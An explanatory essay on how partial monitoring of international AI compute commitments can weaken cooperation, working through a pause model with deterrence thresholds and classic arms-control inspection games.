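# When partial monitoring of AI compute commitments makes cooperation worse

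## Compute commitments, verification and what counts as partial

A compute commitment is a promise by a state or a company to limit, declare or pause some use of AI compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models. For example, two rival states might each agree to declare any training run above a set size. Neither can rely on the other's word, so each wants a way to check. Verification is the full process of collecting evidence, judging compliance and deciding whether to accuse the other of a violation. Monitoring is only the first step, collecting the evidence.

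Monitoring can be absent, partial or thorough. Partial monitoring is often better than none, but weak or patchy checks can cost money without deterring anyone, lead parties to hide their cheating, or prompt accusations against a state that has kept its word. The parties may then cheat more, or end up worse off, than they would have with no checks.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places existing proposals for international agreements of this kind at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. One of the more complete drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between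 10^22 and 10^24. For comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found bans set as high as 10^27 FLOP.

### Why the promise is about compute

The size of a training run is only a stand-in for the danger of the resulting system, which is what worries governments. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call it only "sometimes a proxy" for risk. The case for using it is largely practical. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compared the resources that go into AI by how specific they are to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity and water have many other uses. High-end AI chips have few other uses,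 and a frontier project needs thousands of them for months, usually in large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment.

Inspectors could also, in principle, count new chips at the factory, because TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all advanced processors and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a limit that covers every dangerous run this year may miss some in three years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden facilities to become much harder to find as the size needed for a dangerous run shrinks.

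### Why each side is tempted

Once both states have signed, each can keep the promise or secretly break it, which gives four possible outcomes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assigns illustrative payoffs to these outcomes for a closely related promise, a mutual pause in frontier development. If both states keep the pause, each gets 2.5. If one secretly advances while the other waits, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If both advance, each gets 1.0.

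If its rival is honest, a government gets 3.2 by cheating and 2.5 by being honest. If its rival cheats, the government gets 1.0 by cheating and 0.6 by being honest. Cheating is better in both cases, so two governments that reason this way get 1.0 each, although each would have got 2.5 if both had been honest. This is the prisoners' dilemma. Harack, Trager and colleagues use it in *Verification for International AI Governance* to explain why states that cannot verify an agreement may never reach one, even when both would like to.

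A state may cheat out of greed or fear. Greed comes from the 0.7 it gains by cheating on an honest partner, and fear from the prospect of being the honest partner, left with 0.6. Baker and colleagues focus on fear. They argue that a state that restrains itself alone may fall behind and still face most of the danger, because the hazards of a rival's careless system cross borders. Monitoring can reduce both motives by making cheating riskier and reassuring honest states, but a partial system may achieve one of these effects and undermine the other.

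Gan chose the payoffs, and the dilemma depends on how they are ranked. A government that expected its own secret advance to end in catastrophe might prefer mutual restraint to cheating. It would not want to cheat on an honest partner and would need only reassurance that the partner was complying. A false alarm could then do it more harm than a missed violation. How governments rank these outcomes is an empirical question that depends on their perceptions. Scher and Thiergart write only that some actors "may perceive a strategic benefit" in breaking an agreement.

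Monitoring helps in the dilemma because a side that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. The deterrence threshold is the lowest monitoring intensity at which complying gives at least as high a payoff as secretly violating.

### Four ways for monitoring to fall short

Inspectors may check too rarely. Monitoring intensity is the amount of checking, measured by the rate or probability of detecting a violation. Baker and colleagues estimate that halving the time to detection roughly doubles the cost of most methods, so governments have a constant incentive to spend less. If they monitor below the deterrence threshold, both sides pay for inspections but still gain by cheating.

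Coverage is the share of relevant sites, chips or activities that monitoring reaches, and it can be low even where inspection is intense. The research group Epoch AI, using permits, company documents and satellite images, has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could surely find more. Still, satellite images reliably reveal only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A state that intends to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites and 5% at hidden ones, the chance of catching a careful cheat is close to 5%. Monitoring then does harm because the forbidden work moves to hidden sites while clean reports from the declared ones falsely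 reassure the other party.

Monitoring can also produce false alarms, even when it covers every site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, study a method that looks for the regular rhythm of training in a site's electricity use. They point out that some permitted work, such as running a finished model over a large batch of inputs, may have a similar rhythm and set off the same alarm. If penalties follow alarms, compliant states will sometimes be penalised, which reduces the benefit of complying. If alarms are as common under compliance as under violation, a state gains nothing by complying.

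Lastly, good evidence may come too late or go unused. In Gan's model, a finding deters only if it comes within the response window, the time after a secret violation begins in which the other side can still answer it effectively. Later proof shows the victim what happened but changes little else. Evidence goes unused when inspectors see something odd but have no right to enter the building, or when nobody has agreed what a finding should trigger. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response to a violation unspecified, and Baker and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate step outside their analysis. A government that can neither confirm nor drop a suspicion may prepare for the worst, and its preparations will look like cheating to the other side.

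Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. If inspectors monitor twice as many sites with the same error-prone sensor, they also get twice as many false alarms from compliant sites.

### What an alarm is worth

Two numbers describe how accurate a monitoring system is. The hit rate is the probability that a violation produces an alarm or accusation, and the false alarm rate is the probability that compliance produces one. The hit rate divided by the false alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an alarm indicates a violation. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a detector that sounds every day has a perfect hit rate, but its false alarm rate is also 100%, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its alarms carry no information.

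Take a hit rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 10%, figures chosen purely for illustration. The likelihood ratio is 7.6. Suppose that before any alarm a government puts the chance that its rival is cheating at 10%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance after an alarm:

(0.10 × 0.76) / (0.10 × 0.76 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.076 / 0.166 ≈ 46%

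Out of 1,000 such situations, the rival cheats in 100 and complies in 900. The 100 cases of cheating produce 76 alarms and the 900 cases of compliance produce 90, so 76 of the 166 alarms are true. An alarm therefore raises the probability of cheating from 10% to about 46%, which means the accused state is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. When there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 3%.

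If the government punishes after every alarm, more than half of its punishments fall on a state that did nothing wrong, but if it ignores alarms, they deter nobody. It can do better by collecting more evidence. A second alarm from an independent source with the same accuracy would raise the probability of a violation from 46% to about 87%. For following up ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list steps that escalate from requests for clarification to focused investigation, more intrusive checks and finally a temporary shutdown of suspect computers. Each step needs the other side's cooperation or some way to pressure it, so an alarm is much less useful when nobody can follow it up with an inspection.

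The answer also depends heavily on the starting probability, meaning how likely a government thought cheating was before the alarm. With the same detector, an alarm takes a government that began at 50% to about 88%, and one that began at 1% to only about 7%. Two governments can therefore disagree sharply about the same alarm without either making a mistake. The starting probability also depends partly on the monitoring, because a system that deters well makes cheating rare, and when cheating is rare most alarms are false.

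Real detectors may do much better than the illustration. Kimpson and colleagues caught at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false alarm rate, using simulated power data from an operator who made no attempt to hide. At those rates, an alarm would raise a 10% suspicion to about 91%. But a false alarm rate depends on the period it covers, and their 1% applies to each five-minute stretch of data. A day has 288 such stretches, so an inspector who reacted to each one separately would get about three false alarms a day from an honest site.

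### Worse than what, and on which measure

The claim that partial monitoring makes things worse is incomplete without a comparison, which may be to no monitoring or to thorough monitoring, and a measure of what counts as worse.

Compliance is how often the parties keep their promises, while welfare is what they end up with after losses from violations, monitoring and punishment. Full compliance can leave both sides worse off than having no agreement. In one of Gan's examples, two years into a pause, monitoring strong enough to ensure that both sides complied would be so burdensome that it would leave each with a payoff of 0.7, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. A less burdensome arrangement that tolerates a few minor violations may leave everyone better off than one that prevents them all. Compliance also differs from the number of violations inspectors report, which usually rises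 at first when monitoring improves, even if the parties behave as before.

The alternatives to partial monitoring also need careful definition. "No monitoring" may mean an agreement that rests on trust, or no agreement at all if the parties would not sign without checks. Partial monitoring could do worse than a trusted promise between friendly states and still do better than an open race between hostile ones. Thorough monitoring is better understood as monitoring that reaches the places where violations could happen, finds them often enough and early enough to deter them, and produces alarms that the parties can check and act on. It does not have to be perfect. Harack and colleagues assume that every verification tool has flaws and that states will have to combine several. Partial monitoring unsurprisingly secures less compliance than thorough monitoring, but the claim that it can do worse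 than no monitoring is surprising and needs evidence.

### Three shapes

Suppose monitoring rises gradually from nothing to thorough. Compliance could follow it in at least three ways.

Compliance could improve steadily as checking increases. This would be likely if many companies or agencies made their own decisions and differed in how tempted they were to cheat, since each small increase in checking would lead a few more of them to act honestly. Partial monitoring would then always produce more compliance than none, and the only argument would be over cost.

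Compliance could stay flat as monitoring improves and then jump. A single government that weighs cheating against honesty has no reason to change course until the risk of discovery reaches its deterrence threshold. In Gan's model, that threshold is equivalent to about a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time. Below the threshold, partial monitoring does not reduce compliance, but it can reduce welfare, because inspections cost money whether or not they deter cheating.

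Compliance could also be lower with a little monitoring than with none, then recover as monitoring increases. This would require weak monitoring to do some harm that fades as monitoring improves. False alarms might set off retaliation. A weak penalty might also lead a government that had felt bound by its word to see cheating as acceptable as long as it takes the penalty.

Anyone who compares only no monitoring with thorough monitoring will see an improvement and may conclude that every step between them helps, missing the dip in cooperation. The dip matters for agreements that grow in stages, as Scher and colleagues propose for theirs, because the parties would have to operate for a time under each intermediate level of monitoring. The agreement would have to survive the worst of these levels to reach thorough monitoring.

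## A model of an AI pause: monitoring below the deterrence threshold

In Gan's model of a pause in frontier AI development, each increase in monitoring below the deterrence threshold leaves both countries worse off.

Gan built the model to test *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. In the scenario, the United States and China pause AI development in 2035, when AI is about as capable as top human experts, and restart it in 2040. The model has a leader, a follower six months behind, and a proposed pause of 36 months.

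### The moves and the payoffs

The leader proposes a monitoring intensity m, measured in findings per month, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each country pays 27m up front and cannot recover the payment. Each then chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret.

When only one country advances, inspectors may discover it. Their findings are public and always true, and arrive at random at an average rate of m per month. If a finding arrives within the response window, the honest country can either restart its own programme, which leads to an open race, or keep waiting. If none does, the cheat's advance goes unanswered.

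Gan derives the four payoffs from a few assumptions about what each government wants. Survival is worth 1, and full strategic control of AI is worth another 4, which the two countries split evenly if neither gets ahead. Active development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A catastrophe wipes out the value of survival and control, and it becomes more likely as more countries advance.

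| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country advances and its rival never answers | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

An honest country that learns of a breakout in time gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. This makes its threat to restart believable, and the rest of the model depends on that threat.

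### The threshold and the ceiling

If findings arrive at random at rate m, the chance that at least one arrives within a window of w months is 1 − exp(−mw), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A cheat gets 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and 3.2 if they do not. Against an honest partner, cheating is therefore worth on average

1.0 + 2.2 × exp(−mw)

compared with 2.5 for honesty. The monitoring payment drops out of the comparison because a country has already made it either way. Honesty is at least as good when exp(−mw) is no more than 1.5/2.2, which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.0319. This is the deterrence threshold.

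At that low rate of discovery, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret advance, and 68% of secret advances would succeed before anyone could respond. The threshold still deters cheating because a cheat ends up 1.5 below the honest payoff if inspectors catch it and only 0.7 above if they don't.

Monitoring intensity also has an upper limit. Before monitoring costs, a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept monitoring costs above 1.5. At 27 per unit of intensity, the most they will accept is 0.0556 findings a month, which is called the participation ceiling. Even at the ceiling, inspectors would have only about a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. A government that insisted on better than even odds would therefore push monitoring costs above what either country would accept.

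### Paying for monitoring that does not deter

Gan solves for the range in which a pause can hold, but only implies what happens to countries that agree to less monitoring. The payoffs given here for those lower levels are calculated from the paper's inputs.

Suppose the countries agree on 0.02 findings a month, a little under two-thirds of the threshold. The chance of catching a secret advance within 12 months is about 21%, so cheating on an honest partner is worth about 2.73, more than the 2.5 from honesty. A country that expects its rival to cheat also does better by advancing, which yields 1.0, than by waiting, which yields about 0.69 on average. Both countries therefore advance, and because each has spent 0.54 on monitoring, each ends up with 0.46.

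The table below repeats the calculation for other intensities. It assumes that the countries pause whenever a mutual pause can hold.

| Findings per month | Chance of catching a breakout in time | Value of cheating on an honest partner | What both countries do | Payoff to each after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.20 | Race | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 11% | 2.95 | Race | 0.73 |
| 0.02 | 21% | 2.73 | Race | 0.46 |
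| 0.03 | 30% | 2.53 | Race | 0.19 |
| 0.0319 | 32% | 2.50 | Pause | 1.64 |
| 0.0445 | 41% | 2.29 | Pause | 1.30 |
| 0.0556 | 49% | 2.13 | Pause | 1.00 |

Below the threshold, each additional 0.01 findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 0.27. The payoff is lowest just below the threshold, at about 0.14. A slight increase in the rate of findings from there raises it to 1.64.

Countries therefore lose much more by buying slightly too little monitoring to reach the threshold (1.5 each) than by buying 20% more than they need (0.17 each).

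### Why enough monitoring stops being enough

The threshold depends on the response window, and in Gan's model the window shrinks during the pause. Both countries stop improving their AI systems, so the gap between them stays the same, but they keep adding compute for serving customers and other permitted uses. Gan assumes installed compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute makes it only twice as fast. Each country's capacity for research therefore doubles every year.

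A follower that begins to cheat on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. These ideas help less as the gap closes, so the follower's final progress comes mostly from its own research, which extra compute speeds up. A follower that begins to cheat 12 months into the pause catches up in 8.61 months, and one that begins 24 months in needs only 5.74. The window ends when the follower catches up, because the leader has then lost the lead that it would have restarted to protect.

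A fixed standard for inspectors therefore goes out of date. Suppose a treaty requires them to find any secret advance within a year, and they find one ten months after it began. That is soon enough if the advance began on the first day, but one that began at month 12 would already have overtaken the leader. One of the three questions in the Foreign Service Journal's (2009) test of whether a treaty is "effectively verifiable" is whether the injured side has remedies it can apply in time to reverse the damage.

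Suppose the two countries set monitoring at 0.0445 findings a month, the level that deters at month 12, and never change it. Gan treats each review date as a separate round of decisions with its own monitoring payment, so each row of the table below describes one round, and payoffs do not accumulate across rounds. The windows, the required intensities and the final column are from the paper, and the rest are calculations.

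| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Findings per month needed | Chance of catching a breakout at 0.0445 | Payoff to each if intensity stays at 0.0445 | Payoff to each from a pause at the needed intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 41% | 1.30 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 37% | 1.30 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 32% | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 27% | −0.20 | 1.04 |
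| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 23% | −0.20 | 0.70 |

For the first year, the countries pay for more monitoring than they need. By month 18, cheating is worth about 2.60 to the follower, and the same inspectors, working at the same rate, no longer deter it. In the main example, Gan keeps the leader's window at 12 months, so the leader would still honour the pause if it expected the follower to do so. But the leader can work out that the follower will cheat, so it races to avoid being left behind. Each country ends the round with −0.20, 1.2 less than if it had refused the agreement.

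More monitoring would save the pause at month 18, but the payoff of 1.04 would be only slightly better than racing. The monitoring intensity required for deterrence reaches the participation ceiling at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, any monitoring strong enough to deter costs more than the countries gain from the pause.

The date is sensitive to the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, a pause can hold until month 31.8, when so little of the 36 months remains that the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot start a pause. Slow responses also bring the limit forward, because the time a country needs to restart shortens every window. A one-month delay moves the limit to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Halving the monitoring cost more than offsets the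 two-month delay, giving a limit of month 25.4.

Gan also varies how similar the two countries are. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, so no agreement could begin at the baseline cost. If the leader's window shrinks as well, so that 12 months of full-speed progress would give it a decisive lead, the limit falls to month 12.4.

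### How countries could end up below the threshold

Two governments that understood this would never sign an inadequate agreement. In Gan's solution, the follower rejects any proposal that would burden it and still end in a race, because it could race without that burden. The payoff of 0.46 therefore arises only if a government makes a mistake or accepts a bad agreement for some other reason.

A government might misjudge the window. Suppose negotiators set monitoring at 0.0319 for a 12-month window but overlook the two months the leader's laboratories would need to restart. The true window is ten months, the chance of catching the follower in time is 27%, and cheating is worth 2.60. Both countries race and get 0.14 each. This mistake would be easy to make because nobody can measure the window directly. Gan uses other assumptions about the follower to infer that a large share of progress comes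 from the spread of ideas. The effect of compute on research speed is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make rapid AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval from 3.5 to 8. Gan's square-root rule implies a factor of about 3.2, so the window may shrink faster than the main example suggests.

Suppose both governments sign with monitoring at 0.02, and only one realises that this is too little to deter cheating. The other pauses in good faith and gets about 0.15 on average after monitoring costs, while the one that cheats gets about 2.19. The honest government would have done better in the futile race, and far better without an agreement.

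Political compromise can also lead to this outcome. If one side wants no inspections and the other wants 0.0319 findings a month, splitting the difference at 0.016 gives each about 0.57, which is worse for both than either opening position. Negotiators could easily agree to this if they are used to bargaining over tariffs or missile numbers, where a middle figure usually gives each side part of what it wants.

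The countries might also fail to revise an agreement that was adequate when they signed it. Domestic opposition, an unrelated dispute or a clause that requires unanimous consent could keep monitoring at its original level while compute grows. In the discussion under *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, a member of the team behind Plan A estimates a roughly 10% chance that a covert project reaches its goal undetected before 2040, and a roughly 50% chance that the deal dissolves or becomes significantly degraded by then.

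*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) nevertheless recommends that governments build an incomplete system early, with the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly once the political will exists. This is compatible with Gan's result, because the countries in the model lose by paying for monitoring in a round where it cannot deter. A modest system built before governments rely on it could make later monitoring cheaper and quicker to expand, and both changes would extend the pause. The danger comes if governments sign the pause first and expect to improve the inspections later.

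### Whether the loss would be this large

All of the loss below the threshold is the cost of monitoring, so its size depends on the figure of 27, which Gan chose as an illustration. At that price, adequate monitoring on the first day uses up 57% of what each country gains from cooperating. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, put the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, which might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If monitoring cost a tenth of what Gan assumes, two countries that agreed on 0.02 findings a month would still race, but each would get 0.95 instead of 0.46, so partial monitoring would do almost no harm.

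However, hardware is only part of the cost. Governments would also have to search for hidden sites, employ inspectors and risk exposing military and commercial secrets, which Gan leaves out. A government that fears such exposure would accept less monitoring than the ceiling suggests. In the model, countries also pay the full cost of monitoring even if they race. They would lose less if they could cancel the inspections once the race became open.

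The catastrophe probabilities matter even more, because they determine whether a country would respond to a violation at all. The payoffs use milder probabilities than the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a completed pause 2.3% of the time. At those odds, a leader that discovered a breakout would do better to keep waiting than to join a race that would probably destroy both countries. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it until 6.1 months of safety research during the pause had made a race survivable enough for the leader's threat to join one to be believable. The agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. Gan also tries a milder scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 28% of the time. The threat is then believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from a pause that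 they would pay for adequate monitoring only for the first 0.1 months, or about three days.

Plan A's response to cheating is harsher than a restart. Each country would place its data centres where the other could destroy them. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that governments would carry out such an attack. A country that retaliated would lose its own data centres too, and the cheat might already have copied its best model elsewhere. If Davidson is right, even prompt and accurate monitoring would do little to deter cheating.

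Davidson reaches the same conclusion as Gan about growing compute, with far more extreme numbers. In Plan A, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson calculates that if the deal broke down in 2040, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would run about 600 times faster than without the earlier build-up, so one that would have taken a year could be over in a day. Under Gan's formula, even a one-week window requires about 1.7 findings a month, thirty times the participation ceiling.

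As a remedy, Davidson leans towards banning new compute and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. In Gan's model, the window stops shrinking if the follower's research capacity stops growing. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and Davidson thinks progress through more compute is probably safer, partly because large models can reason in text that people can read.

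But the growing stock of compute helps a cheat only if the cheat can get access to it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. With a ten-year window, the threshold falls to about 0.0032 findings a month, or one every 26 years. If inspectors also kept new chips out of hidden sites, the window would shrink much more slowly, since only better software could speed up the project.

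Gan's numbers better describe a government that turns its declared data centres to forbidden work. It would have far more compute and a much shorter window, but inspectors would be inside the building. A single figure for monitoring intensity doesn't capture this difference. An agreement needs a separate threshold for each way of cheating, and it fails if monitoring falls below any one of them. Compute may also grow more slowly during the pause than Gan assumes. The figures Davidson quotes from the Plan A team imply that the stock of compute would double every one to three years from 2034 to 2040, compared with every six months in Gan's model.

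The value of a successful breakout is also open to question. In Gan's simulation, a follower overtakes the leader if it cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full 36 months. But after the scheduled restart, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to gain a military advantage before the other caught up. If only the final result mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat and the threshold would be much lower.

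Findings in the model are always true, so more monitoring never produces false accusations, which can wear down a lasting agreement. Even accurate, adequate monitoring does not guarantee a pause, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, at any level of monitoring. At the threshold on the first day, two governments get 1.64 each if they expect restraint from each other and 0.14 each if they expect each other to race.

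## Inspection games: when an inspector should look and when to accuse

In Gan's model of an AI pause, inspectors work at an agreed rate and everything they find is true. Real inspectors choose when to use a visit and, if the evidence is doubtful, whether to accuse. The inspected side plans around both choices.

Inspection games model a contest between an inspector and a party that might gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) explains that the aim is to find an inspection scheme that gives the party a reason to obey. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control problems of the 1960s and surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

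### A fixed number of visits

In the early 1960s, talks on a nuclear test ban stalled over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) recounts how the dispute led the game theorists Harold Kuhn, Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler to study a dilemma that any quota creates: an inspector who uses a visit on one suspicious event has fewer left to deter a later violation.

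Dresher's game of 1962 has a set number of periods and a smaller number of inspections. The inspected party may violate once, in a period of its choice, and it sees every visit, so it always knows how many remain. If it violates during an inspection, the inspector catches it and the game ends. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a general version. If a successful violation is worth 1 and getting caught costs 1, then with n periods and m inspections the violator can expect to gain

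C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n.

With three periods and one inspection, this comes to 2/4, or 0.5. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. The last period gets more weight because the violator can act safely once the inspection has been used. With ten periods, which could stand for ten suspicious events in a year, three inspections leave the violator an expected gain of 0.48 and seven leave it 0.04. On these assumptions, the gap between the American and Soviet positions mattered a good deal.

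Von Stengel also shows that the inspector's best schedule stays the same no matter how many violations the other side intends. Inspectors therefore do not need to know whether they have already missed a violation.

### A single round

A one-round game shows the effect of each side's payoffs more clearly. Suppose a state gets 0 if it complies, 2 if it violates undetected and −3 if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses 0.2 by inspecting, 2 from an undetected violation and 1 from a detected one, so detecting a violation improves its payoff by 1. Each inspection detects a violation with probability d and never leads to a false accusation.

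If the inspector looks with probability p, the state's average payoff from violating is

2 × (1 − pd) − 3 × pd = 2 − 5pd

Complying pays 0, so the state violates whenever pd is below 0.4. If d itself is below 0.4, even constant inspection does not deter.

When d is above 0.4, the only stable outcome is for the inspector and the state both to choose at random. If the inspector always looked, the state would comply, and the inspections would waste money. If the inspector then stopped, the state would violate, and the inspector would start looking again. In the stable outcome, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium, each side's probabilities leave the other indifferent between its options.

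The inspector must look with probability p = 0.4/d to leave the state indifferent between complying and violating. The state must violate with probability q = 0.2/d to leave the inspector indifferent, because the expected value of a catch, qd × 1, then equals the 0.2 the inspector loses by looking.

| Chance that an inspection finds a violation | How often the inspector looks | How often the state violates | Inspector's payoff | Inspector's payoff if it can commit in advance |
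|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | −1.90 | −1.90 |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | −0.80 | −0.16 |
| 80% | 50% | 25% | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| 100% | 40% | 20% | −0.40 | −0.08 |

If an inspection has a 10% chance of catching a violation, it costs more than it is worth, so the inspector does not inspect. At 30%, the expected benefit exceeds the 0.2 cost, so the inspector always inspects, but the state still always violates. Compared with no inspections, the state loses 1.5 on average and the inspector gains 0.1, which leaves them 1.4 worse off in total with no improvement in compliance. The AI pause model has the same kind of loss below its deterrence threshold, though that loss came from the cost of monitoring and most of this one comes from punishment.

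Above 40%, the two models differ. In Gan's model, a mutual pause becomes possible at the threshold, and nobody who joins it cheats. In the inspection game, violations fall to about half of all rounds and then decline slowly as inspections improve. Even perfect inspections leave violations in 20% of rounds, because the inspector would stop looking if violations were any rarer.

### Why heavier penalties buy fewer inspections

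Suppose a treaty raises the state's loss from getting caught from 3 to 8. The state is now indifferent between complying and violating when pd is 2/10, or 0.2, so with perfect inspections the inspector looks in 20% of rounds instead of 40%. The state violates as often as before, because its violation rate depends on the cost of inspecting and the value of a catch to the inspector, and neither has changed. With half as many inspections, undetected violations occur in 16% of rounds, up from 12%.

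Von Stengel's general formulas have the same pattern for any payoffs of this type. The inspection rate depends only on the inspected party's payoffs, and the violation rate depends only on the inspector's. A government that wants fewer violations should therefore change the inspector's payoffs. Halving the cost of an inspection or doubling the value of catching a violation halves the violation rate.

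A heavier penalty can still reduce violations when detection is poor. If an inspection finds only 30% of violations, the original penalty does not deter the state, but the heavier one lowers the threshold to 20%. The state then violates in 67% of rounds instead of all of them.

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derives several "paradoxes of information" about arms control, including that governments use a verification technology less often the better it is. The table above shows the same pattern once detection is good enough to deter violations. As the chance of finding a violation rises from 50% to 100%, inspections and violations both fall by half. A critic who judged an agreement by the number of inspections would therefore conclude that it was decaying when it was working better. Below the level needed to deter violations, better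 detection increases inspections. Raising the chance from 10% to 30% takes the inspector from never looking to always looking, but compliance stays at zero.

### Committing in advance

In Dresher's game, every gain for one side was a loss for the other. In 1966, Maschler changed the game by assuming that both sides prefer compliance to a violation that inspectors catch, since a caught violation means that the inspection system has failed to deter. He also let the inspector announce a random schedule beforehand and be bound by it.

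In the one-round game with perfect inspections, a committed inspector announces that it will inspect with probability 40%, the same rate as before. At that rate the state is indifferent between complying and violating, but it complies because the inspector could make complying strictly better by announcing 41%. The inspector now loses only an average of 0.08 a round from its visits and avoids the violations, which used to cause losses four times as large. The state's payoff is 0 with or without commitment. Von Stengel proves that, in general, commitment eliminates violations without changing the inspection rate or the inspected party's payoff.

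Heavier penalties become useful again if the inspector can commit to an announced inspection rate. When the loss from getting caught is 8, a rate of 20% secures full compliance at half the cost.

The commitment is hard to keep because, once the state complies, each visit costs money and finds nothing, so the inspector would rather not go. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, points out that an observer who has induced compliance would do best to stop challenging the other side, but simply assumes that the observer cannot stop. O'Neill thinks modellers should not assume this unless they can identify a political mechanism that would make a government keep its commitment.

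Some mechanisms are plausible. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel", a device that decides at random whether an inspection takes place, with odds that both sides can check. A treaty could also pay for a permanent inspectorate in advance. Skipping a visit would then save almost nothing, and the formula for the violation rate gives a rate close to zero when the cost of inspecting is close to zero. For AI chips, War on the Rocks describes an agreement whose parties would settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. This would bind governments at the later stage, when they have evidence and must decide how to respond.

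Even a binding schedule cannot make up for a small quota. In the game with several periods, the inspected party complies while inspections remain and violates once they run out. With three inspections in ten periods, the inspections run out early enough for a safe violation 48% of the time, compared with 4% with seven inspections. An AI agreement that allowed three visits a year would have the same weakness if the inspected side could count them.

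### Where to send too few inspectors

Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort*, ask how an inspector with fixed resources, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, should divide its effort among several parties, and how much effort it needs to deter them all. An equal split can leave every party with slightly less inspection than is needed to deter it.

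*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) illustrates this with a town of 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police cannot tell them apart and can check only 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of a check, which deters nobody, and 50 people commit crimes. Suppose instead that half of the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, that eye colour is unrelated to crime, and that the police announce they will check every brown-eyed citizen and no one else. Then no brown-eyed citizen commits a crime, and only the 25 blue-eyed citizens inclined to crime do.

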